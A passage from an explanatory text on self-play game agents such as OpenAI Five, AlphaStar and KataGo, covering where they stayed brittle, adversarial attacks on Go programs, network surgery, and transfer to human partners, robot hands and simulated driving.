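The five heroes also worked together in a way that no human team can. Identical copies of one network controlled them, and each copy received almost the same information, so all five could respond to an opening at the same moment without anyone calling for an attack. Human teammates have to talk, and they may disagree. The June 2018 version had no explicit communication channel between the heroes, though the final design shared part of each copy's processed observations with the others. Part of OpenAI Five's teamwork therefore came from its design, but the network had to learn which tower to attack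 and when to retreat.

Two results suggest that reflexes and information were not enough to win. The June 2018 version of OpenAI Five won games against a semi-professional team, even though the commentator Blitz judged it about average at last-hitting (landing the final blow on a soldier to collect its gold), a skill that depends heavily on timing. In the August match against the commentators' team, OpenAI Five lost the game in which the audience picked its heroes, although its reaction time was the same as in the two games it won.

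The best evidence is OpenAI Five's improvement between 2018 and 2019. It lost two of three games to the professional team Team Secret and then both games in Vancouver, with a reaction time of about 200 milliseconds. It later won all twelve games that Berner and colleagues list against professional teams between October 2018 and April 2019, with almost the same reaction time and the same kind of data feed. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training computation. Since the physical advantages had hardly changed, the improvement must have come mainly from what the network had learned.

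OpenAI Five's success was surely due in part to better fighting. Irpan (2019), writing the day after the OG match, thought the program looked like a player with very good mechanics, and that its most impressive plays seemed very difficult for a person but not impossible. But the agents also improved when OpenAI made distant rewards count for more, which is hard to explain by faster or more precise control. Strategy and coordination probably account for more of OpenAI Five's success than of AlphaStar's wins in January 2019. How much more is uncertain, because OpenAI did not report how well the final agent would have played with slower reactions, or if checking its opponents' health and items had taken time.

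## Where did their play stay brittle, and why does self-play leave gaps?

OpenAI Five lost only 42 of its 7,257 Arena games in April 2019, but ten of those losses came in a row against the same team. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten straight about once in a thousand tries, and a team would need to win about 93% of its games to have an even chance of such a streak. These players had probably found something that worked nearly every time against a program that won 99% of the games people finished. Brittleness means this kind of sharp loss of skill in situations unlike those in training.

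### How people beat OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five's 42 defeats came against 29 of the 3,193 teams that took part. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first human win came only after 459 games, and the 115 players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, an expert level. Brockman said that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue every weakness, and that nobody had found the easy tricks that defeat hand-written programs.

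According to ONE Esports, the team with ten straight wins relied on split-pushing. In Dota 2, computer-controlled soldiers march along three lanes towards the enemy base, and heroes usually attack buildings alongside them. Split-pushing means attacking in a lane that the enemy heroes have left open and avoiding a fight when they arrive. This kept the team out of the large group fights where OpenAI Five was at its best.

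The players also killed OpenAI Five's soldiers before they reached the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy soldiers are nearby, so this kept the program's heroes from breaking in. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to hit a building and get away. They bought items good for damaging buildings, and once OpenAI Five's main building was exposed, they destroyed it before the program's heroes reacted.

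These are ordinary Dota 2 tactics, but OpenAI Five had probably seldom played an opponent that avoided fights for a whole game, because it trained against copies of itself, which fought as readily as it did.

Self-play may not explain every gap. Players need special items to see invisible heroes, and hand-written rules chose what OpenAI Five bought. Brockman called the scripted parts a clear weakness that training would not change, though he said the program could still learn to handle invisibility.

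Even at 45 minutes each, the 7,257 games add up to no more than about 0.6 years of Dota 2, which OpenAI Five played in less than four minutes of training. After 45,000 years of play it still had a weakness, which people found in four days because they were looking for one. They could try an odd idea, see that it partly worked and build the next game around it.

### The earlier defeats

OpenAI ran Arena partly because it already knew that its one-against-one bot had such weaknesses. At the 2017 world championship, visitors played more than 1,000 games against that bot and tried to beat it by any means. OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three types:

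- **Leading soldiers away.** A player repeatedly got the bot's soldiers to chase him as soon as they appeared. Dozens of them ended up following him around the map, and the bot eventually lost its tower.
- **Buying speed.** Two early items made the player's hero much faster than the bot's. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then had to use the head start to get a second.
- **Landing several early spells.** A few strong players killed the bot at the start by hitting it with three to five spells in quick succession.

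The last of these took a lot of skill, so it is weak evidence of brittleness. Leading the soldiers away is much better evidence, since a person would soon notice a crowd of soldiers running the wrong way. OpenAI thought it could fix each problem by adding the situation to training, as it had after Pajkatt's win with the early magic wand. But it also wrote that the five-player game would need a system able to handle "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen".

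Between 5 and 23 August 2018, OpenAI Five won three games against strong teams and lost five, according to Berner and colleagues. The wins took 17 to 25 minutes and the losses 36 to 52, though the contrast is exaggerated because the human teams cut all three wins short by surrendering. OpenAI Five could overwhelm a good team early, but it played worse than professionals in longer games.

The Wire reported after the two games in Vancouver that OpenAI Five's heroes tended to stay together when they should have spread out over the map, and that they wasted powerful spells on opponents who were nearly dead. In OpenAI's account of the first game, the program recovered from a poor start and then lost to a series of high-level strategic pushes by paiN Gaming. OpenAI attributed the defeats to too little training, bugs and the remaining scripts, not to a change to the courier rules six days earlier.

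More training did help with long games. In October 2018, OpenAI Five beat the professional Team Lithium three times, and two of those games lasted more than 48 minutes.

Another weakness in the final version involved the hero Earthshaker, whose Fissure ability raises a long wall of rock that units cannot cross. Good players use it to trap enemies or cut off their retreat. Berner and colleagues report that the agent had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, so Earthshaker did badly in training games and the program rated the hero lower than people do. In self-play, if no copy of the agent can use Fissure well, none gets much practice against an opponent who can.

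### AlphaStar's defeats

In January 2019, MaNa won an exhibition game against an AlphaStar agent that had trained for only seven days. The agent had built an army of Stalkers, and *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* credits MaNa's win to careful scouting and an overpowering army of Immortals. DeepMind's leaderboard had rated this agent above 7,000, higher than almost any human player. That rating came largely from games against other agents, which may not have countered a Stalker army as MaNa did.

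MaNa and TLO had little chance to learn from their earlier defeats. In those matches, DeepMind used a different agent from its league for each game, each with its own preferred strategy, so a player who found a weakness in one game could not count on it in the next.

The final version won 61 of its 90 rated games against people: 25 of 30 with Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other races. The online service tries to match players of similar strength, so a correctly rated player loses about half the time, and the 29 losses are not in themselves a sign of brittleness. Results varied with the opponent's race, but the samples are too small to show much. The Zerg agent, for example, won five of six games against other Zerg players and five of ten against Terran.

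DeepMind also tried to keep opponents from knowing they were playing AlphaStar. It stopped an earlier round of rated games because AlphaStar was no longer anonymous after 50 games, and it spread the final games over several accounts. This made the rating fairer, but it kept people from doing what the best Arena team did, a limit of the test that Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge.

### An opponent that cannot learn from losing

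OpenAI switched off learning during Arena, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so every team played the same version. Successful teams repeated what had worked. AlphaStar's weights also stayed fixed while it played people. A program that doesn't learn from its losses can keep losing to the same plan.

Professionals rely on adapting. After OG lost to OpenAI Five, its player N0tail said that his team would surely win at least one game out of five against the program, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. Irpan, who reports the interview, predicted before Arena opened that somebody would find a strange strategy the program could not handle. Somebody did, though such strategies were rarer than he seems to have expected.

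Letting OpenAI Five keep learning as it played would hardly have helped. A 45-minute game has about 20,000 timesteps, and OpenAI Five used about 3 million for each of the roughly 7 million gradient steps in its training run. One defeat would have supplied 0.7% of the data for a single step, and all 42 defeats less than a third. To learn a defence against split-pushing, OpenAI Five would have needed many practice games against opponents who used it, and someone would have had to create those opponents first.

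### Why practice against copies leaves gaps

An agent in self-play learns about the situations that it and its copies create. At 45 minutes a game, 45,000 years of Dota 2 is about 500 million games. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain way of using invisibility turned up in one game in a million. OpenAI Five would have seen it about 500 times, or once in every 440 parameter versions. With so little practice, it could forget what it learned from one encounter before the next.

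Playing ten times as many games would raise the number to 5,000, but only if the tactic stayed equally common. Training tends to make it rarer because early attempts lose, which is also why AlphaStar would have given up on aircraft without human games. Later copies then get less practice at defending against the tactic. An opponent who used it well could now win, but no such opponent appears in training, so nothing pushes either copy to change and the training results don't reveal the weakness.

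Copies can also adapt to one another in ways that make no sense against people. Shortly before a match in 2017, OpenAI's one-on-one bot began to lose a lot of health in the first minutes of each game. The team considered going back to an older version. The bot turned out to be baiting its copies, which became too aggressive when they saw a weakened opponent. OpenAI used an older version for the opening of the next match, and further self-play later taught the bot to counter the bait.

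Strategies can also form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. A StarCraft II player might attack early, defend heavily or concentrate on the economy. The early attack beats the economic strategy, which leaves the player with few soldiers at first. Heavy defence beats the early attack, and the economic strategy beats heavy defence with a much larger army later. Suppose the stronger strategy in each pairing wins 70% of the time.

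An agent that starts with early attacks will learn, by playing against copies of itself, to defend, then to build up its economy, and then to attack early again. After three rounds it is back where it started, though it seemed to improve steadily because each new version beat the previous one 70% of the time. Whichever version the engineers freeze will lose 70% of its games to an opponent who knows its strategy and plays the one that beats it.

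An agent that picks each strategy a third of the time is safe from this. Against an early attack, for example, it wins

(50% + 70% + 30%) / 3 = 50%,

and the same holds against the other two. Such a mixture is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent can do better than break even by changing strategy. To get there, an agent has to remember all three strategies at once, and plain self-play gives it no reason to practise against a strategy that its latest copy has dropped.

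### OpenAI's remedy: playing against the past

Berner and colleagues call this kind of forgetting strategy collapse, and it is why OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against older versions. The system stored a copy of the agent every 10 versions and gave each copy a score q. It then chose copy i as an opponent with probability

p_i = e^(q_i) / Σ_j e^(q_j),

so a copy whose score is one point lower comes up about 37% as often. When the current agent beat copy i, the copy's score fell:

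q_i ← q_i − η / (N p_i),

where N is the number of stored copies and η is 0.01. When the old copy won, its score stayed the same.

Dividing by p_i makes up for the fact that some copies play more often than others. If the current agent beats copy i with probability w_i, the copy's score falls on average by

p_i × w_i × η / (N p_i) = w_i η / N

per game against the past. A copy that loses every game therefore sinks twice as fast as one that loses half of them. The agent spends most of these games on versions that can still beat it.

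Berner and colleagues do not report results from training without older opponents, so it is unclear how much those opponents helped. Older opponents can protect only against strategies that the agent once used. If no version had ever been good at split-pushing, even a store of 22,000 old versions would not include an opponent that was good at it.

### AlphaStar's remedy: opponents that look for weaknesses

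DeepMind expected cycles to be a bigger problem in StarCraft II and built AlphaStar's league to deal with them. A well-known solution, fictitious self-play, has an agent practise equally against all its past versions. This wastes many games on opponents that the agent beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues therefore chose opponents by how hard they were. Agent A meets opponent B with probability

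f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum covers all the candidates C. The usual choice of f was

f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Agents that were struggling used f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about equal strength. The table shows both for an agent with three possible opponents, taking p = 2 as an example.

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal choice | Hardest first, (1 − x)² | Closest match, x(1 − x) |
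|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The difference matters most when a league contains one rare but effective counter-strategy. Suppose an agent beats 899 opponents 95% of the time and one other opponent only 10% of the time. If every opponent were equally likely to be chosen, the agent would meet the difficult one in about 0.1% of its games and could ignore it while still doing very well on average. With the hardest-first rule and p = 2, it meets that opponent in 26% of its games.

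Choosing well among past opponents still does not create new ones. For that, DeepMind trained exploiters, agents whose job is to find weaknesses in others. The final league had twelve agents in training:

- **Three main agents**, one for each race. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players, chosen by difficulty. The remaining 15% went to past main agents they could no longer beat and to old main exploiters.
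- **Three main exploiters**, which trained against the main agents. When one beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a frozen copy of it. The exploiter then went back to the network that had only imitated people, and started looking for another weakness.
- **Six league exploiters**, which looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. After saving a copy, each had a 25% chance of starting again from the imitation network.

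An exploiter only has to beat the main agent, not play StarCraft II well in general. Even a strange early attack that loses to most opponents is useful if it beats the main agent, because the main agent then has to learn to stop it. The Arena team played roughly the same role against OpenAI Five, but OpenAI Five had finished training and couldn't learn from its losses.

### How well the league worked

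Vinyals and colleagues tested different ways of choosing opponents in a reduced set-up with one map and one race. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
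| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current agents, half hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the best one, but it typically lost more often than it won against at least one older version of itself. The ratings alone would not have revealed this. Practising only against past versions prevented this forgetting but made learning much slower. Combining the two methods avoided both problems.

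The exploiters made a larger difference:

| League | Rating of the main agents | Performance against the other leagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

For the last column, DeepMind let each league field its best mixture of agents against the others. A high figure means a league can exploit its rivals without being easy to exploit. Adding exploiters also meant training more agents, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. Still, the rise from 6% to 62% is large, and it suggests that a league of main agents alone had many weaknesses its own members never found.

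Cycles were common among the exploiters and very rare among the main agents. DeepMind counted trios in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. About 3 million of these included an exploiter, and about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. There were fewer possible trios of main agents, but a much smaller share of them were cycles, about one in 20,000 compared with one in 40 for trios with an exploiter. Both shares are rough estimates based on how often the league saved copies of its agents.

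Main exploiters also did worse against the main agents as training went on, which fits the main agents' improvement against the 17 opponents kept out of the league. But people had picked those opponents' strategies from ones they already knew, such as building flying units early or attacking immediately with defensive cannons. An agent can be ready for every known strategy and still have a weakness nobody has thought of, and the main exploiters had only a limited time to find one before starting again.

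### A simple way to beat superhuman Go programs

Go is a much harder test. KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned through self-play and is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose it as a deliberately difficult target in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat that copy. The adversary could look up what KataGo's network would do in any position, but it could not see the network's weights, and in the game it could only make legal moves.

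The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing in such positions and repeated the attack.

The second adversary exploited a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It induced KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured all of it. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It won 96% of games when the patched version examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well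 above the best human level, and 72% against the unpatched version examining 10 million positions per move.

Yet this adversary plays Go badly. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but even amateurs beat the adversary. This is a rock-paper-scissors cycle that includes a superhuman player, and earlier research had suggested that such cycles should become rare as players get better. The same adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry out the attack themselves.

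OpenAI Five and AlphaStar could be more vulnerable than KataGo because they choose their actions without searching ahead, which gave KataGo some protection. On the other hand, an attacker in Go can see the whole board and has time to set a trap precisely. Hidden information and constant movement would make that harder in Dota 2 or StarCraft II. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind reported training a new adversary at length against its finished, frozen agent, so nobody knows how many games such an adversary would have won.

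### Can more training close the gaps?

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it against the ring attack by starting a small share of self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The improved KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but further training of the adversary produced a variant of the attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added positions from that variant to the training, but another variant won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move.

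They also found an unrelated weakness. A different adversary got KataGo to give away two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating positions prohibited that. This worked in 91% of games at a lower level of search.

The second defence resembled AlphaStar's use of main exploiters. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself until it learned to beat that adversary. The adversary then trained to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries from its training. But a new adversary that had seen none of the earlier rounds, and had used less than 5% as much computation as the defender, still beat it 81% of the time with another version of the ring attack.

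To a human player, these variants are all much the same and about equally easy to stop. KataGo had learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general point that a ring of stones can be surrounded.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was the problem. The same attack beat it. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program has little incentive to explore when its opponent is equally strong and chooses moves the same way.

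The defences helped. They made attacks require more compute, and some attacks became much less effective when KataGo searched further ahead. AlphaStar's league may have closed more gaps than the nine rounds in Go did, because it ran several exploiters at once, kept their copies and used human games to keep strategies varied. But the Go results make it hard to accept DeepMind's falling exploiter scores as proof that few weaknesses remained. Some adversaries in the nine rounds got stuck, which made KataGo look safer than it was.

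A strong record in public play, like that of the self-play agent for Generals.io, doesn't rule out a hidden weakness. KataGo had been available for about three years before Wang and colleagues published their attack on it.

More self-play evidently removes weaknesses that the copies run into. OpenAI Five got better at long games because its copies played plenty of them. But self-play works poorly for weaknesses that no copy exploits, and running more copies at once does not help unless some have an incentive to play differently. When developers know of a gap, they can build opponents that exploit it and have thousands of copies practise the defence. Compressed experience is very effective for this kind of practice. It is harder to find the gap and to learn a defence that also works against the next variant of the exploit.

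### How much does a 1% loss rate matter?

By most standards, OpenAI Five was robust. It faced thousands of unfamiliar teams, many of which wanted to embarrass it, and lost about one in a hundred completed games. Human champions lose far more often. Most of its losses were to experts, and the tactics that beat it took skill to carry out.

Whether the 1% can be trusted depends on who the next opponent is. Suppose a share s of future opponents know a method that works 90% of the time and the others win 1% of their games. The program then loses

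s × 90% + (1 − s) × 1%

of its games. If one opponent in a hundred knows the method, the loss rate is still only 1.9%. If half of them know it, the rate is about 45%. The program has not changed at all between the two cases.

Arena lasted only four days, which limited how far such knowledge could spread. WIN.gg reports that only three teams had beaten OpenAI Five after the first 1,000 games, a loss rate of roughly 0.3% if each had won once. The rate in the remaining games was about 0.6%. The numbers are small, and one team's winning streak accounts for much of the increase, but a rise is what one would expect if players were learning from one another. If OpenAI had left the same version online for a year, the loss rate would probably have kept rising.

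For this reason, the average win rate is a poor guide in areas like fraud or computer security, where opponents look for whatever works and then repeat it. A weakness can also matter when nobody is looking for it. For example, a program that plans foundations might get 1% of them wrong. If the mistakes are scattered at random, the program may well be better than most builders. But if they all happen on one kind of clay, it will fail at nearly every house in a district built on that clay, and if its weights are frozen, it will make the same mistake there the next year.

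## Did the learned skill carry over to new rules, new partners or the physical world?

Eight days before the match with OG, OpenAI moved OpenAI Five to a new release of Dota 2 with new items and abilities. The program continued with its existing network, and the trained weights still worked after the task changed. This is one kind of transfer. People also use the term when the same training method teaches a new network a different task, or when a network trained in a simulator works on a real machine. The Dota 2 and StarCraft II projects provide good evidence about the first kind, but most of the evidence about the other two comes from later work on robots, cars and language models.

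### Operating on a trained network

The task changed throughout OpenAI Five's ten months of training. Valve, which makes Dota 2, released new versions of the game, and OpenAI's engineers kept changing what the network could observe and control. Many of these changes altered the size of the network's layers, so the old weights no longer fit. The changes came about every two weeks, but training a new network to a high level took months.

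Berner and colleagues instead edited the trained network to fit the new design and still play as before, which they called surgery. They report more than twenty surgeries, although their dated list of successful surgeries and major changes has only 15 entries after the start of the run.

The aim was that, in any given game situation, the edited network should give every action the same probability as the old one. The easiest change is to add an input. In October 2018, for example, OpenAI began telling the network when the monster Roshan would reappear. Suppose that a unit in the network receives two inputs, 4 and 5, and multiplies them by weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Its output is

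0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.

The engineers now add a third input, the 3 minutes left until Roshan returns, and give it a weight of zero:

0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 + 0 × 3 = 1.

The output is the same, so the agent plays exactly as it did. Training can still move the new weight away from zero, because the weight's gradient depends on the input, which is 3, and on whether a higher output would have helped. If it would have, training might raise the weight to 0.01. The output then becomes 1.03, and the network has started to use the new information.

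When OpenAI added units inside the network, it gave them random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so the units differed from one another but had no effect on the next layer at first. If all their weights had started at zero, the new units would have computed the same thing, and training would have kept changing them in the same way. This method does not work for the network's memory, where every unit feeds back into the others. When OpenAI doubled the memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units, it gave the new connections small random weights, choosing the largest weights that did not noticeably lower the agent's TrueSkill rating.

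OpenAI Five adapted smoothly to new releases of Dota 2 because its old policy already played them well enough, although no edit to a trained network can guarantee the same play when the game's rules change. After such an edit, called "surgery", the team kept the learning rate at zero for the first several hours so that practice games under the new conditions could accumulate before the weights changed.

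Surgery shows that most of what OpenAI Five had learned was still useful after modest changes, but not that the agent could master a changed game quickly. At OpenAI Five's usual rate, the eight days before the OG match were enough for about 2,000 years of practice with the new release.

### The cost of never starting again

OpenAI called the agent that it trained from scratch after the OG match Rerun. With about 20% of the computing power for learning, it beat OpenAI Five's final version in over 98% of games. (Berner and colleagues say that Rerun took two months, but in the same section they date it from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is less than four weeks. An appendix gives the end date as 12 July and records a change of settings on day 42, so "June" is probably a slip.)

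Surgery was still worthwhile, because retraining for two months after each of about twenty major changes would have made the project take 40 months instead of ten. But the agent that underwent repeated surgery plateaued at a lower skill level than the one trained without it.

One likely reason is that surgery is much better at adding parts than at removing them. Taking out an input usually changes how the agent plays, so OpenAI left obsolete inputs in place and fed them constant values. These inputs included 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment with team spirit, the setting that controls how far heroes share their rewards. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member found that with all 128 set to zero, the agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. Ordinary training had never made this improvement, perhaps because the shaped reward stayed about the same even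 though the agent won more often.

The order in which an agent learns things can also matter. The Divine Rapier made Rerun worse until the team banned the item, but it had caused no such trouble for OpenAI Five in the original run, which encountered it only after its heroes had begun to share their rewards fully. A hero that dies drops the Rapier, and anyone can pick it up. OpenAI suspects that this made rewards too erratic for Rerun's value function to learn from.

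Rerun's success doesn't isolate the effect of surgery, because Rerun also avoided months of bad settings and failed experiments. Still, it suggests a risk for systems that are meant to learn continuously for years. Such a system may retain effects of conditions that no longer exist, and its owners may not notice because it keeps improving. OpenAI found out by training a new agent, which was feasible because the simulator could supply thousands of years of new games under the final rules. Someone whose system had learned from real-world events could at best replay old records.

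### New heroes and new maps

OpenAI's test of larger hero pools provides some evidence that skill transferred between heroes. Using 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early training by only about 20%. Each game has ten heroes, so any one hero appears in 59% of games with the smaller pool and 12.5% with the larger one. If the agent had to learn each hero separately, the larger pool should have made learning nearly five times slower. Much of what it learned with one hero must therefore have helped with others, as one would expect of basics such as collecting gold and retreating when badly hurt.

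OpenAI rated all the agents in this test on games with the same five heroes. Every agent had practised with those five, so the result doesn't show how well an agent would play a hero it had never encountered. Skill may also carry over less between heroes at higher levels of play, where the peculiarities of each hero matter more. That would fit the slow progress of the agent OpenAI later trained with up to 25 heroes.

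AlphaStar was similarly restricted, playing its rated games on four maps it had trained on. When Blizzard replaces the maps used for ranked games, human players have to learn the new ones, but they can apply their general understanding of StarCraft II. AlphaStar's rating doesn't show whether it could do the same.

### Playing alongside people

People also played on teams with OpenAI Five, which had trained only with copies of itself as teammates. These mixed teams did well, but a very strong player can improve a team without cooperating much. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the AI players' individual skill may explain the result better than any ability to work with people.

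"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" argues that self-play should work worse for cooperation than for competition. An agent trained with copies of itself expects everyone to play as it does. When others play differently, the agent often does better than expected against an opponent but usually does worse than expected with a partner. In one of the paper's examples, an agent facing an opponent chooses a move that should earn it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the agent chooses a move that will earn 8 points if its partner responds correctly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

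Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a dish. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. Others began with self-play, then gradually switched to practising with a small network trained to imitate a human player from about eight recorded games per kitchen.

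The self-play agents did extremely well when paired with copies of themselves. They did much worse with a simulated human partner, and struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with simulated humans scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the agents' habits.

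Some of those habits were rigid. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. If the human started filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents were adapted to everyone walking in the same direction for a given part of the job, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

OpenAI Five's success with human teammates is compatible with the Overcooked results. An agent in a narrow kitchen can stop all work by standing in the wrong place, but a Dota 2 hero can help its team a lot on its own. OpenAI Five also had to play with constantly changing combinations of heroes and items, while each Overcooked agent learned just one kitchen. Carroll and colleagues think training on many kitchens might force self-play agents to learn more general ways of coordinating. One could separate cooperation from individual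 skill in Dota 2 by comparing how OpenAI Five performs alongside good human teammates and alongside teammates who do nothing.

Later researchers tried training agents with more varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. One of them, CoMeDi, which had learned to deal with a range of conventions, scored higher with its human partners than an expert human did, though only by a narrow statistical margin. But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with many partners and still ruined a person's plan to make tomato soup by adding onions, which made the soup worthless. Its practice partners had differed in how they made the highest-scoring soup, but none had preferred tomatoes. Like opponents in competitive self-play, practice partners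 prepare an agent only for the kinds of behaviour they show.

### From Dota 2 to a robot hand

OpenAI reused Rapid, the system that trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, to train a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used PPO and a network with memory, as OpenAI Five did, but trained the network from scratch and without an opponent. The network accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months, on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each.

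An ordinary program solved the puzzle by working out which faces to turn, and the network learned to turn them and flip the cube over without dropping it. This skill depends on friction, how the cube's plastic parts catch on one another, and slight delays in the motors, none of which a simulator can reproduce exactly.

The team measured the real hand and improved the simulation to match it. They then relied on a method they called automatic domain randomization, which carries the idea of randomised training conditions further:

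1. Training begins with a single version of the simulation, based on the measurements.
2. The system tests the agent at the edge of the permitted range for one property, such as the size of the cube.
3. If the agent does well enough there, the system widens the range a little. If the agent does badly, the system narrows it.
4. The system repeats this for every property as the agent improves.

By the end of training, the simulated cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across, and gravity varied from about 60% to 140% of its real strength. An agent that can handle this much variation in simulation is more likely to handle the physical world.

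Akkaya and colleagues tested each agent ten times on the physical hand, using the same difficult scramble. A full solution took 43 steps, each a face turn or a flip of the cube.

| Training | Average steps completed | Got at least halfway | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
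| The same agent, using cameras to read the faces | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate means two solutions in ten attempts. The scramble was about as hard as a Rubik's Cube can be, so the hand would have done better on most others. However, the first three rows come from trials with a special cube whose built-in sensors measured how far each face had turned. When the hand had to rely on cameras to measure the turns, it never solved the scramble.

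High scores in simulation did not reliably predict high scores on the robot. In an easier task, turning a plain block to a series of positions, the agent with manually set ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulation but 2.7 on the real hand. The best agent with automatic ranges did about as well in simulation, averaging 46.7, but far better on the real hand, averaging 32. OpenAI was also surprised when an agent from its earlier robot project fell from an average of 18.8 successes to 4 after the team modified the hardware.

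The best agent also adjusted to the particular cube and hand it was using. In simulation, its first flip took about 5.6 seconds, but it eventually needed only about 4. It slowed down again when researchers wiped its memory. Its weights did not change during these trials. Training on many versions of the task had taught it to gather information about the current one, at least when each action had a visible result within seconds.

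The robot hand supports the claim that OpenAI's method works beyond Dota 2. The simulator did not have to be exact, but it had to be fast and contain enough variation to cover the ways it was wrong. People who could check the results on a real hand also had to do a great deal of work.

### Learning to drive by self-play

Driving combines the difficulties of the robot hand and Overcooked, because it involves both physics and people. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple applied self-play to driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once on one machine with eight GPUs. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians shared each world, and a single network controlled all of them.

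One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. That is about 9,500 years of driving, counting each road user's time separately. At the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000. The network had 6 million adjustable numbers, compared with OpenAI Five's 159 million, and was trained with the same algorithm, PPO. Its training used no recordings of human drivers.

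The driving network learned from a detailed shaped reward. The simulated drivers earned points for reaching their destinations and keeping to their lanes, and lost points for collisions, harsh braking and running red lights. The researchers weighted these rewards and penalties differently for different drivers, so that some were cautious, others tended to run red lights and a few would drive against the traffic. The different weights gave copies of the same network a reason to behave differently, which ordinary self-play does not provide.

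Without further training, the network beat the best previous results on three public tests of simulated driving. Two of these use roads and situations recorded in real cities. Most of those situations last 8 to 14 seconds, and simple formulas control the other cars, which in one of the tests follow paths that people had driven. Such cars cannot respond as a person would to something unexpected, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues are rather generous in describing the network as driving among human drivers.

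In longer simulations, the trained drivers averaged 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. The comparison favours the program, because all the other road users were copies of it and the researchers had set every one to put safety first.

Later results make it less clear that self-play, or so much of it, was necessary. *CaRL* (2025) used the same learning rule without self-play and with a thousandth of the data. It scored 93.1 on one of the three tests, compared with Gigaflow's 93.8. Its simulator was slower, so it needed about as much computing power overall. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training one car among other traffic with self-play, in which up to eleven cars shared a policy. Self-play brought no consistent improvement across six tests, even with twice as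 many updates. The number of simulated years is a poor measure of what a driving program has learned, as it was for AlphaStar.

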